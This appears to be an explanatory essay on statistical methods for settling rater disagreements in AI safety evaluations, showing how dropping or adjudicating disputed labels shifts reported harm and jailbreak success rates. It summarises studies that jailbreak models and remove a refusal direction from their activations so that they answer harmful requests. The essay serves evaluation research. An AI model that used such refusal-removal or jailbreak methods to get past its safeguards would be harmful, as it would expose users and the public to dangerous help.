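# Third-Rater Adjudication in AI Safety Labelling and Its Effect on Measured Harm Rates

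## What happens when two raters disagree about whether a response is harmful?

Third-rater adjudication is a way to settle disagreements between people who label data. In AI safety evaluation, the data are a language model's responses to a set of prompts, many of which ask for something dangerous. People label each response harmful or safe, and the evaluators publish the percentage labelled harmful. Two people often label the same response separately, to guard against one person's mistakes. When they disagree, the evaluators have to decide what to do with the response before they can calculate the percentage. That decision can change the published figure even though the model's output stays the same.

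Suppose a user asks a model how to produce a poisonous gas at home. The model warns that people die this way and refuses to give quantities or steps, but describes in general terms the kinds of products the user would need. Two raters can both read this response correctly and still disagree. One marks it harmful because it brings the user a little closer to the goal, and the other marks it safe because nobody could carry out the plan from what is there. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), describes responses ranging from complete refusal through partial assistance to explicit compliance. A form that offers only "harmful" and "safe" has no option for the middle of that range. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, includes a "controversial" label for responses that a reader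 could take either way depending on the user's intent. An evaluator who wants a single percentage still has to count each of those responses as harmful or safe.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that can lead raters to disagree: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether its output could cause harm. The paper's labelling guide weighs the two differently by topic. For weapons or hacking, a response that supplies steps counts as harmful even if the steps would not work; for fake news, the response must have a plausible harmful consequence. Two careful raters using this guide could still disagree about the gas example, because they would have to decide whether a general hint counts as a step.

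The harm rate is the share of evaluated responses that raters label harmful. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, computes it as unsafe outputs divided by all outputs. When the prompts are attempts to make a model misbehave, the harm rate is called the attack success rate (ASR). Wan and colleagues found this measure in 66 of the 76 papers they reviewed on red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). A disputed pair is two independent labels on the same response, one harmful and one safe. The third rater, or adjudicator, gives the final label on a disputed response. Adjudication is blind when the adjudicator does not see the earlier labels, the model's identity or the experimental condition, such as which version of a prompt produced the response.

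In Wan and colleagues' study, the paper's first author assigned all 1,040 human labels, so the data cannot show where a second rater would have disagreed. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one explicit reference point rather than as the truth.

### Ways to settle a dispute

Evaluators have six main options.

- Drop the response. It leaves both the count of harmful responses and the total. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, does something close to this when it checks an automated judge against crowd workers. Three workers compare each pair of responses, and the paper reports the judge's agreement with them only where at least two chose the same option. On helpfulness, one sample in 50 had no such majority.
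- Count it as safe, so that a response is harmful only if both raters say so. An evaluator could just as mechanically count every dispute as harmful.
- Ask a peer third rater, someone with the same training and instructions as the original pair, who does not see their labels.
- Ask a senior expert. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phone apps, two product-operations professionals labelled outputs without seeing the model's identity or each other's judgements, and a third expert adjudicated.
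- Have the two raters discuss the response until they agree.
- Have them discuss it, and escalate to a third person only if the discussion fails.

Dropping disputed responses is the only option that shrinks the denominator, which affects the harm rate more than it may seem. Counting them as safe keeps them in the denominator but decides their label in advance. The other four options add another judgement, and they differ in who makes it and what that person knows at the time.

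### Three current procedures

Hazra and colleagues based their published harm rates on the majority vote of three AI models and checked those votes against human labels. Two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled a sample of 900 single replies and 300 longer conversations as unsafe, safe or unsure. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and a third reviewer decided only the cases that both had marked unsure.

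The procedure for labelling the benchmark's questions had one more step than the procedure for the models' responses. Pairs of raters discussed their disagreements live, and a senior researcher in the learning sciences gave the final label if they reached no consensus. In a separate stage, three crowd workers voted on whether each question fitted its assigned risk category, choosing aligned, not aligned or unsure. All three gave different answers on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and the senior researcher decided those. Such a split was possible only because the form offered three answers, since three people choosing between two, such as harmful and safe, always produce a majority.

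In *ATTCK-R*, a study of multi-turn jailbreaks by Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity independently scored 300 conversations as no violation, violation or severe violation, and settled every disagreement by discussion alone. After discarding conversations with a broken format, the researchers had 279 final labels, which they used to choose an automated judge. Before measuring agreement, they merged the two grades of violation because they considered the line between them subjective even for experts. Yet their attack success rate counts only severe violations. If one student chose "violation" and the other "severe violation", the merged labels match, although the difference would decide whether the attack counted as a success.

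Discussion can change the labelling rule as well as the label. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, eight raters in two groups labelled individual sentences. All eight then reviewed the disagreements with the authors, refining the definitions as they went. A refined definition can affect how sentences that nobody had disputed should be labelled.

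Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, a dataset for training safety classifiers, used majority votes instead. Twelve raters supplied at least three labels for every item and were told not to look at each other's labels. Agreement between raters was about 74%. The raters judged each conversation as a whole, so an "unsafe" majority might reflect the user's request and not the reply. When the majority label was "unsafe", three language models therefore voted separately on the reply.

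The raters in that project could also mark an ambiguous item "Needs Caution", which the researchers counted as safe in all the experiments they report. Such a mapping can settle a disagreement without further review. If three raters label a conversation "safe", "Needs Caution" and a harm category, and the evaluators convert the labels before counting votes, the conversation is safe by two to one. Treating "Needs Caution" as unsafe would reverse that result.

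### Why a peer third rater gives the majority of three

If there are only two possible labels and the raters are interchangeable, calling a third rater only for disputes gives the same results as collecting three labels on every response.

If two raters give a response the same label, harmful or safe, they already form a majority of three, and a third rater cannot change it. If they disagree, the third rater's label decides the majority. Adjudication by a peer, which uses a third rater's label only when the first two disagree, therefore gives every response the same label as a majority vote of three peers would. The harm rate is also the same.

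If two raters label 200 responses and a third, their peer, labels only the 20 they dispute, the total is 420 labels. Having all three vote on every response would take 600. The extra 180 labels would not change any final label, though they would show how often a third rater disagrees with two who agree, which may be worth knowing.

Having a third rater label only the disputed responses is equivalent to having all three raters vote on everything only if the third rater would give a disputed response the same label either way. If the third rater is a senior expert, the equivalence also fails on responses that the first two raters agreed about. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that someone with programming experience can judge whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Similarly, two raters who don't know chemistry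 may agree that a response is harmless when a chemist would see that it is harmful. If the chemist's judgement deserves to prevail over one of them, it may well deserve to prevail over both, but a majority vote of three would not allow that, and a chemist who sees only disputes never reviews the responses they agreed about. The final labels then follow the chemist's standard on disputed responses and the ordinary raters' standard on the rest.

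An adjudicator who sees the earlier labels does not cast an independent vote, even if they have the same training as the original pair. They may lean towards the rater with the better reputation, or towards "harmful" because one rater was worried. The count is still two to one, but the adjudicator's vote depends partly on the earlier labels, and the same adjudicator might have voted differently without seeing them. How much expertise and information an adjudicator should have is a separate question.

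### How evaluators measure agreement

Evaluators usually report how well the original raters agreed, based on their independent labels before adjudication. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses on which the two labels match. Raw agreement can be high even when the raters don't read the responses, because two people who label nearly everything safe will match most of the time.

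Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Rahman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 for their merged labels, and Hazra and colleagues report 0.76 for their two doctoral students.

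Here is an invented example in which two raters label 200 responses and about two in five are harmful.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Rater A: safe | 8 | 110 | 118 |
| Total | 78 | 122 | 200 |

The two raters agree on 180 of the 200 responses, labelling 70 harmful and 110 safe, so their observed agreement is Pₒ = 0.90. Rater A labels 41% of the responses harmful and rater B labels 39%. By chance they would both choose harmful on 0.41 × 0.39 = 0.16 of responses and both choose safe on 0.59 × 0.61 = 0.36, so the expected agreement is Pₑ = 0.52. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79.

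Now let the same raters label 200 responses from a much safer model, again with 20 disputes.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Rater A: safe | 8 | 178 | 186 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Raw agreement is still 0.90. But rater A now says safe 93% of the time and rater B 95%, so they would agree by chance on 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.887 of responses. Their actual agreement is only 0.013 above chance, out of a possible 0.113, so kappa drops to about 0.12. Statisticians call this drop in kappa despite unchanged raw agreement the prevalence paradox.

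Low kappa despite high raw agreement is common in safety work, where the harmful label may be rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports high raw agreement but kappas below zero between automated judges and human raters on types of violation that the agents seldom commit. In Wan and colleagues' study, the human rater marked 48 of 1,040 responses as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of those and flagged 45 others. These counts give agreement on 960 responses, or 92%, and a kappa of 0.21.

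In the extreme case, one rater gives every response the same label. If rater B marks everything safe, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share that rater A marks safe, so kappa is zero however high that share is. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which gathers reports of AI harms from social media, records a kappa of 0.000 for this reason in some of its samples. It also gives raw agreement and Gwet's AC₁, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one label dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also gives raw agreement. For the two tables above, AC₁ is 0.81 and 0.89, which ranks them in the opposite order to kappa.

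An evaluator cannot use these three coefficients to predict how the disputes would be resolved. They depend only on the original two raters' labels, so they would stay the same whether a third rater called all 20 disputed responses harmful or none of them. Rater A made 12 of the 20 harmful calls and rater B made 8, but this does not help much because the rater who is quicker to see harm is not necessarily right. For the safer model, the harmful count after adjudication could be anywhere from 2 to 22 out of 200, with a kappa of 0.12 in every case.

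## How does the choice of denominator change the reported rate?

For the safer model in the kappa example, an evaluator who drops the 20 disputes reports 2 harmful responses out of 180, or 1.1%. Sending the disputes to a third rater instead gives a rate between 1% and 11%. A short formula gives the difference between the two rates.

### The formula

Let A be the number of responses that both raters call harmful, S the number that both call safe, and D the number on which they disagree. These add up to N, the total. The agreed-only rate leaves the disputes out:

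R = A / (A + S)

The adjudicated rate puts them back. If the third rater labels a fraction q of the disputes harmful, qD responses join the harmful count, and all D return to the denominator:

adjudicated rate = (A + qD) / N

Now let d be the dispute share, D / N. The agreed responses make up a share 1 − d of the total, and a fraction R of them are harmful, so A / N = (1 − d)R. Substituting that into the adjudicated rate gives

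adjudicated rate = (1 − d)R + dq

This is a weighted average of the harm rate among agreed responses and the harm rate among disputed ones. Subtracting R leaves the difference between the two published figures:

adjudicated rate − agreed-only rate = d(q − R)

Adding adjudicated disputes to the agreed responses raises the harm rate only when a larger share of the disputes than of the agreed responses is labelled harmful. Disputes resolved as safe also enter the denominator, and they lower the rate. If the third rater calls half the disputes harmful, the rate moves closer to 50%, whether it started above or below.

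Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 300 jailbreak prompts, once with a defence and once without. In each run, the raters disagree on 30 responses, and the third rater calls 15 of them harmful.

| | With the defence | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful (A) | 12 | 240 |
| Both raters say safe (S) | 258 | 30 |
| Disputed (D) | 30 | 30 |
| Agreed-only rate | 12/270 = 4.4% | 240/270 = 88.9% |
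| Adjudicated rate | 27/300 = 9.0% | 255/300 = 85.0% |

Including the same 15 harmful and 15 safe decisions roughly doubles the defended model's rate and lowers the undefended model's rate by about four points. The formula gives the same changes, with 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.044) = +4.6 points for the defended model and 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.889) = −3.9 points for the undefended one.

To lift the adjudicated rate above the agreed-only rate, the third rater would have to call only two of 30 cases harmful with the defence on, but 27 of 30 with it off. Adjudication can therefore raise a low harm rate much more easily than a high one, and developers hope to publish low rates.

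The choice of denominator also affects how effective the defence looks. On the agreed responses, the defence cuts attack success from 88.9% to 4.4%, a factor of 20. After adjudication, the factor is a little over nine. The drop in percentage points changes less, from 84.4 to 76.0. It shrinks by a tenth, the share of responses in dispute, because that share and the third rater's split are the same with and without the defence.

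### How far a third rater can move the rate

An evaluator can bound the adjudicated rate without knowing anything about the third rater. The rate is A/N if the third rater labels every disputed item safe, and (A + D)/N if they label every one harmful. These bounds always differ by d. In the example, they are 4.0% and 14.0% with the defence on, and 80.0% and 90.0% with it off.

Counting every dispute as safe gives the lower bound. At low harm rates, dropping the disputes gives nearly the same figure (here, an agreed-only rate of 4.4% against a lower bound of 4.0%).

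The bounds hold as long as nobody revisits the labels on which the first two raters agreed. They limit how far adjudication can move the published rate, but a rate within them can still be wrong.

Economists use the same reasoning when some of their data are missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits a population rate into a part for people whose outcomes the researcher observes and a part for those whose outcomes are missing. The data give the rate for the first group, but the rate for the second could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the range for the overall rate is exactly as wide as the second group's share of the population. In safety labelling, the missing outcome is a settled label. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) uses the term "worst case bounds" for limits of this kind, which rest on no assumptions and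 give the widest range consistent with the data.

Collecting more responses does not narrow the bounds. An evaluator who labels 3,000 responses instead of 300 reduces the sampling error, but if the raters still dispute one response in ten, the bounds are still ten points apart. For this reason, Manski separates sampling error from the uncertainty due to missing outcomes, which remains until someone obtains better data, in this case by reading the disputed responses.

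One objection is that such bounds are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the errors it allowed for were so large. The objection is partly fair for the defended model, whose bounds are ten percentage points apart around a rate of 4.4%. But a safety evaluator can narrow the bounds by paying someone to label the disputed responses, which are still on file, whereas a survey researcher often has no way to reach the people who did not answer.

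An evaluator who presents the agreed-only rate as the rate for all responses has to assume that q equals R, meaning that disputed responses are harmful as often as agreed ones. Statisticians call the corresponding assumption about data "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It looks especially doubtful for harm labels, because raters tend to disagree about partial answers and vague hints, and there is no reason for these to be harmful at the same rate as clear refusals and clear instructions taken together.

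The assumption fails in HateXplain, a dataset of social-media posts that people labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the test posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. On the paper's counts, dropping the disputed posts would lower the combined share of hate speech and offensive posts from 59.4% of all 1,924 test posts to 48.3% of the 974 on which annotators agreed.

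Whether the agreed-only rate is higher or lower than the rate for all posts depends on what counts as a dispute. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts, the annotators were choosing only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they would have agreed on a form that offered just "harmful" and "normal". If those 405 posts count as agreed and harmful, the agreed-only rate is 875 out of 1,379, or 63.5%, which is 4 points above the rate for all posts. If they count as disputed and are dropped, the agreed-only rate is 11 points below it. Safety evaluators who use graded labels, as Rahman and colleagues did, face the same choice.

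### When two models change places

The denominator can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose each model answers the same 200 prompts, and the third rater again calls half of the disputes harmful.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 30 | 20 |
| Both raters say safe | 160 | 130 |
| Disputed | 10 | 50 |
| Agreed-only rate | 30/190 = 15.8% | 20/150 = 13.3% |
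| Adjudicated rate | 35/200 = 17.5% | 45/200 = 22.5% |
| Lowest possible adjudicated rate | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Highest possible adjudicated rate | 20.0% | 35.0% |

Model 2 looks safer when only the agreed responses are counted, but more harmful when the disputed ones are adjudicated and included. It might seldom refuse outright and often give vague, partial answers. Raters disagree on a quarter of its responses, and an evaluator who drops disputes leaves that quarter out of its harm rate.

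The reversal can happen without an even split. If the third rater calls the same fraction of disputes harmful for both models, their harm rates are equal when that fraction is 25%, and model 2's rate is higher when the fraction is larger. Even if the third rater called all ten of model 1's disputes harmful, raising that model's rate to 20%, model 2 would have a higher rate if 21 of its 50 disputes were called harmful.

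The bounds show that the ranking could reverse, even before a third rater is hired. Model 1's adjudicated rate must fall between 15% and 20%, and model 2's between 10% and 35%. Because these ranges overlap, the first two raters' labels cannot settle which model has the higher adjudicated rate. If the ranges did not overlap, no third rater could change the ranking. A reversal is also impossible if the two models have the same dispute share and the same fraction of disputes resolving as harmful, as in the defence example, where adjudication narrows the gap but keeps the order.

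Two models whose answers differ only in how ambiguous they are can therefore appear to differ in safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect from labelling errors. In its example, two systems each give in to exactly half of all attacks, and an automated judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. If the judge's mistakes are mostly missed successes for one system and mostly false alarms for the other, the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Equal accuracy on both systems does not prevent this false difference. Similarly, applying the same rule to both models, such as "drop every dispute", does not guarantee a fair comparison when the rule removes 5% of one model's responses and 25% of the other's.

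### A study that had no third rater

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) study how language models with different internal designs represent refusal. They look for a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that is associated with refusing harmful requests. They then remove that direction and count how many more harmful requests the model answers. As a control, they remove a random direction. If the refusal direction does what they claim, removing it should raise the count much more than removing a random one.

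An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, scored the responses for the paper's main results. To check its scores, two people independently labelled 300 responses. They saw only the request and the response, not the model, the condition or the judge's decision. Their main label was whether the response gave meaningful help towards the harmful request. They agreed on 89.0% of responses, with a kappa of 0.80.

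Bosco and Srinivasan counted a response only when both raters agreed. They excluded 34 unresolved responses, about 11% of the 300, and explain that they had no third rater to break the ties. Agreement of 89.0% would leave 33 disputes, and they do not explain the extra one.

The researchers chose the 300 responses by dividing the material into cells, one for each combination of model and condition, and sampling at random within each cell so that its harm rate would be unbiased. Excluding the disputed responses afterwards partly undoes this. The remaining responses are a random sample of those on which these two raters would agree, and their harm rate matches the rate for the whole cell only if the disputed responses are harmful equally often.

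Few responses remained in some cells. For RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the raters found harmful help in 60.7% of 28 responses after the refusal direction was removed, and in 5.9% of 17 responses after a random direction was removed. The judge's rates, on a much larger set, were 54.7% and 32.3%. Bosco and Srinivasan take the human labels as a sign that the judge overstated attack success in the control, and that the real effect of the refusal direction is therefore clearer than their main results suggest. They say the human counts are too small to replace the judge's figures and serve only as a check on the direction and rough size of the effect.

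The 5.9% rate is one harmful response out of 17. The paper gives the number of responses kept in each cell but not the number dropped, so readers can't calculate the bounds for that cell from the published figures. The table below uses hypothetical numbers of dropped responses to show how they could change the rate.

| Responses dropped from the control cell (hypothetical) | Rate if all were safe | Rate if all were harmful |
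|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/19 = 5.3% | 3/19 = 15.8% |
| 5 | 1/22 = 4.5% | 6/22 = 27.3% |
| 11 | 1/28 = 3.6% | 12/28 = 42.9% |

At the study's average dispute share, the cell would have lost about two responses. If it began with at least 28 responses, the number that survived in the other RWKV-6 cell, it lost at least eleven, though the paper does not say that the two cells started with the same number. Counting seven dropped responses, all harmful, would bring the control's rate to 33.3% and remove the disagreement with the judge.

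This cell may have had more than its share of disputes. Bosco and Srinivasan report that the altered RWKV-6 often opens with an apology and then either complies or starts repeating itself. A keyword check that searches only the first 200 characters for signs of refusal scored the control at 0.7%, while Llama Guard scored it at 32.3%. Since the automated scores differed so much, two human raters may well have disagreed about the same responses.

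The exclusions affect the paper's central comparison for RWKV-6 much less than they affect the control rate itself. For the control rate to equal the other cell's, reported as 60.7%, at least 21 of the 34 excluded responses would have to come from these two cells, and all of them would have to be resolved as harmful in the control and safe in the other cell. This is very unlikely, so the exclusions leave the size of the effect uncertain but cast little doubt on its direction within this sample.

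Counting the dropped responses could reverse a smaller difference. For the attention layers of Zamba2, a hybrid model, the raters found 2 of 14 responses harmful (14.3%) after removal of the refusal direction and 1 of 15 (6.7%) after removal of a random direction, the control. If two of the responses dropped from the control were harmful, counting those two would raise its rate to 3 of 17 (17.6%), above the rate for the refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan already treat this comparison as undecided.

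The rate is also subject to sampling error. The paper uses 95% Wilson intervals for its other rates, and the same kind of interval for one harmful response in 17 runs from about 1% to 27%. That range covers only sampling error among responses that raters can agree on, and doesn't account for the responses they couldn't agree on.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), another study that alters models' activations, had a similar proportion of difficult cases and kept them. Two people scored 180 responses on a numerical scale. A blinded adjudicator gave the final score for the 17 responses where their scores differed by three points or more, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the rest. All 180 responses stayed in the results, so the denominator did not depend on how often the raters disagreed.

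### What the agreed-only rate measures

The agreed-only rate measures how often harm occurs among responses that are easy enough for two people to agree on. The adjudicated rate covers every response the evaluator collected. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates a defined quantity, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities behind them are comparable. One of their examples is a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The researchers had sampled 392 responses to each prompt for the higher-scoring method and judged the most promising one, but had sampled only one response for the other method. Even a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

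Comparing an agreed-only rate from one paper with an adjudicated rate from another is a milder form of the same mistake. It is also hard to spot because papers often define their attack success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code, as Chouldechova and colleagues found.

Comparing two agreed-only rates avoids that mismatch, but the set of responses the raters agree on differs from one model to the next. In the ranking example, both models answered the same 200 prompts, yet the agreed-only rates cover 190 of model 1's answers and 150 of model 2's. Replacing a rater with someone stricter or rewriting the guidelines also changes which responses drop out of the denominator, even if the model's text stays the same.

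For measuring how often a model produces harm so plain that two people recognise it independently, A/N is better than the agreed-only rate because it divides by every response. A/N is 15% and 10% for the two models in the ranking example.

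## When is an adjudicated rate closer to the truth than an agreed-only rate?

The adjudicated rate differs from the agreed-only rate by d(q − R), but which one is closer to the true harm rate depends on the kinds of mistakes raters make. Suppose for now that every response is either harmful or safe, regardless of its label. A rater's sensitivity is the chance of labelling a truly harmful response harmful, and specificity is the chance of labelling a truly safe response safe. A rater with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 labels one in ten harmful responses safe and one in ten safe responses harmful.

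### A model of rater errors

Let p be the true harm rate, and assume every rater has the same sensitivity s and specificity c. Assume also that raters err independently, so that rater B is no more likely to miss a truly harmful response if rater A missed it too. The same holds for errors on truly safe responses.

Both raters recognise a harmful response with probability s², both miss it with probability (1 − s)², and they disagree about it with probability 2s(1 − s). For a safe response, they both get it right with probability c², both raise a false alarm with probability (1 − c)², and disagree with probability 2c(1 − c). Let a be the share of all responses that both call harmful and b the share that both call safe:

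a = ps² + (1 − p)(1 − c)²

b = p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)c²

Each way of handling disputes then has an expected harm rate.

| Method | Expected harm rate |
|---|---|
| One rater, no second label | ps + (1 − p)(1 − c) |
| Agreed responses only | a / (a + b) |
| Peer third rater | a + 2ps²(1 − s) + 2(1 − p)c(1 − c)² |
| Error-free third rater | a + 2ps(1 − s) |

A peer acting as third rater labels as harmful a fraction s of the disputed items that are truly harmful and a fraction 1 − c of those that are truly safe. An error-free third rater labels all of the truly harmful items as harmful and none of the safe ones.

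The next table shows the model's results for 1,000 responses, of which 200 are truly harmful. In Case 1, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. In Case 2, sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.98.

| | Case 1: truly harmful | Case 1: truly safe | Case 2: truly harmful | Case 2: truly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 162 | 8 | 128 | 0.3 |
| Both raters say safe | 2 | 648 | 8 | 768.3 |
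| Disputed | 36 | 144 | 64 | 31.4 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

### Case 1: equal errors in both directions

A single rater would report a harm rate of 26.0% instead of the true 20%, because the 80 false alarms outnumber the 20 missed harms. Dropping the disputed items leaves 170 harmful labels out of 820, or 20.7%. If a third rater settles the disputes instead, the rate is 21.7% with a peer and 20.6% with a rater who makes no errors. Dropping the disputes therefore gets closer to the true rate than having a peer settle them.

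This happens because the raters dispute 18% of both the harmful and the safe responses. Dropping the disputes removes both kinds in proportion, so 164 of the remaining 820 responses, exactly 20%, are truly harmful. The only error left comes from the agreed responses, where both raters call eight safe responses harmful and two harmful ones safe. Adjudication by a peer keeps those errors and adds new ones, because the peer calls about 14 of the 144 safe disputes harmful and misses about 4 of the 36 harmful ones.

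This result does not depend on the true rate being 10%. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and better than chance, two raters who agree are right more often than a majority of three. In Case 1, an agreed label is right 98.8% of the time and a majority label 97.2%. The agreed-only rate is therefore closer to the truth than the peer-adjudicated rate at any true rate except 50%, where the errors cancel and both rates are exact.

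### Case 2: raters who miss harm

Raters without technical training may rarely call a safe response harmful but often miss a working synthesis route or usable malware. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful and each rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. A single rater would then report a harm rate of 17.6%, and the agreed-only rate from two raters would be 14.2%. Having a third rater with the same accuracy settle disagreements raises the rate to 18.0%, while an error-free third rater raises it to 19.2%.

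Dropping disputes is now the worst choice. The raters disagree on 32% of the harmful responses but only 4% of the safe ones, so two-thirds of the disputed responses are truly harmful. Among the remaining responses, the true harm rate is 15.0%, and the measured rate is lower still because both raters missed eight harmful responses. Using the first rater's labels alone would give a better estimate.

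A smaller change in the raters also makes the adjudicated rate closer to the truth. If specificity stays at 0.90, as in Case 1, and only sensitivity falls to 0.80, the agreed-only rate drops to 17.2%, while adjudication by a peer gives 20.2%. An error-free third rater gives exactly 20.0%, even though 16 of the 1,000 labels are still wrong, because the first two raters' eight shared false alarms cancel their eight shared misses.

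In epidemiology, Marshall and Graham proposed the same shortcut, estimating the link between an exposure and a disease using only people whose two exposure assessments agreed. Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that this estimate is biased.

### Case 3: some responses are harder than others

Both cases so far treat every harmful response as equally easy to recognise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, instead assume that annotators always agree on easy items and independently flip a coin on hard ones. They had seen people reverse some of their own decisions about metaphors on a second look four to eight weeks later, and thought coin-flipping was a reasonable first model of such items.

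Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are easy, 5% of these (45) are harmful, and raters always label them correctly. The other 100 are borderline, and each rater labels them by coin flip. Of these 100, 60 are harmful, so the true harm rate is (45 + 60) / 1,000, or 10.5%.

| | Easy | Borderline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Both raters say safe | 855 | 25 | 880 |
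| Disputed | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Two raters agree on 950 of 1,000 responses and label 70 of those harmful, so the agreed-only rate is 7.4%. If a peer guesses at random on the 50 disputed responses and calls 25 of them harmful, the adjudicated rate is 9.5%. An error-free third rater finds 30 harmful responses among the 50, which gives a rate of 10.0%.

Adding raters and keeping only unanimous responses would move the rate further from the truth. With three raters, 57.5 of an expected 925 unanimous responses (6.2%) carry the harmful label. As the number of raters grows, the rate approaches 5%, the harm rate among easy responses.

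Beigman Klebanov and Beigman nevertheless recommend testing algorithms only on agreed items, and they consider extra annotators an improvement. They want to compare algorithms on items whose labels are settled, and chance agreements add noise to that comparison. They estimate that if two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, and both categories are equally common, about 11% of the agreed items matched only by chance. Extra annotators reduce that percentage. An evaluator who wants the harm rate of everything a model wrote also needs to count the disputed items, which this filter removes.

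*ForeSight* (2026) studies how to predict from a model's internal states whether its response will be harmful. Its main experiments use only responses that three judge models label unanimously. For Qwen3-8B on the HarmEval prompts, all three judges called 9 responses harmful and 458 safe, and they split on the other 83. The harm rate is 1.9% among the unanimous responses and 8.4% by majority vote over all 550. *ForeSight* uses the labels to study a predictor, so neither rate is its result, but the filter would affect any harm rate calculated from the retained responses.

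Case 3 also assumes how many of the borderline responses are harmful, which the raters' labels cannot confirm. If only 20 of the 100 were harmful, the true rate would be 6.5%, but the raters' coin-flip labels would look the same. The agreed-only rate would still be 7.4% and the peer's still 9.5%, while an error-free third rater would report 8.0%. Dropping the disputes would then give the rate closest to the truth.

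### Mistakes that both raters make

In the original Case 3, even an error-free third rater finds 100 harmful responses instead of 105. The missing five come from borderline responses on which the raters agreed by chance. Of the 25 that both called safe, 15 were harmful, and of the 25 that both called harmful, 10 were safe. Nobody looks at these again because nobody disputed them. In the model of Cases 1 and 2, the error that remains after perfect adjudication is

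(1 − p)(1 − c)² − p(1 − s)²

which is the share of responses with a shared false alarm minus the share with a shared miss.

The formula understates the problem if raters tend to make the same mistakes. Walter and Irwig think clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients in the same way. In Case 2, each rater misses 40 of the 200 harmful responses, and both miss 8 of them if their errors are independent. If the raters instead lacked the same technical knowledge and both missed 30, their raw agreement would improve from 90.5% to 94.9%, but the rate after error-free adjudication would fall from 19.2% to 17.0%.

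In medical testing, rechecking only the disagreements is called "discrepant resolution". The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advises against using the results of this method to estimate a test's accuracy. In an example from its guidance, a new test and an existing one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about seven of those. They miss the condition in six patients and report it in one who does not have it.

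| | Patients counted as having the condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed results only | 40 of 211 | 19.0% |
| Disputes resolved without error | 46 of 220 | 20.9% |
| Truth | 51 of 220 | 23.2% |

Resolving the nine disputes closes less than half the gap to the true rate. The FDA says that estimating accuracy without bias requires checking at least some of the patients on whom the tests agreed. It also warns against treating higher agreement after resolution as evidence of accuracy, because settling each dispute with a coin flip would also raise agreement.

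Some researchers follow this advice. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, the researchers ran a third test on samples with conflicting results. It matched the new test in 55 of 86 conflicts and the older one in 31. They left the original results unchanged because they had not run the third test on the other samples and it could also be wrong.

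In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) studied whether US grants were for research. Three people labelled 651 grant descriptions, then resolved their disagreements on 152 of them through discussion. The study included these decisions in its reference labels, and 53 of them differed from the original majority label. The three readers did not revisit the other 499 descriptions. Koomullil acknowledges this and treats the result as one way of applying the labelling guide, but we still don't know how many of the 499 labels a new reader would change.

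### When each rule comes closest

The next table extends the model of Cases 1 and 2 to a much lower harm rate, and adds raters who over-report harm.

| Sensitivity, specificity | True rate | Agreed-only | Peer | Error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90 | 20% | 20.7% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.90, 0.90 | 2% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
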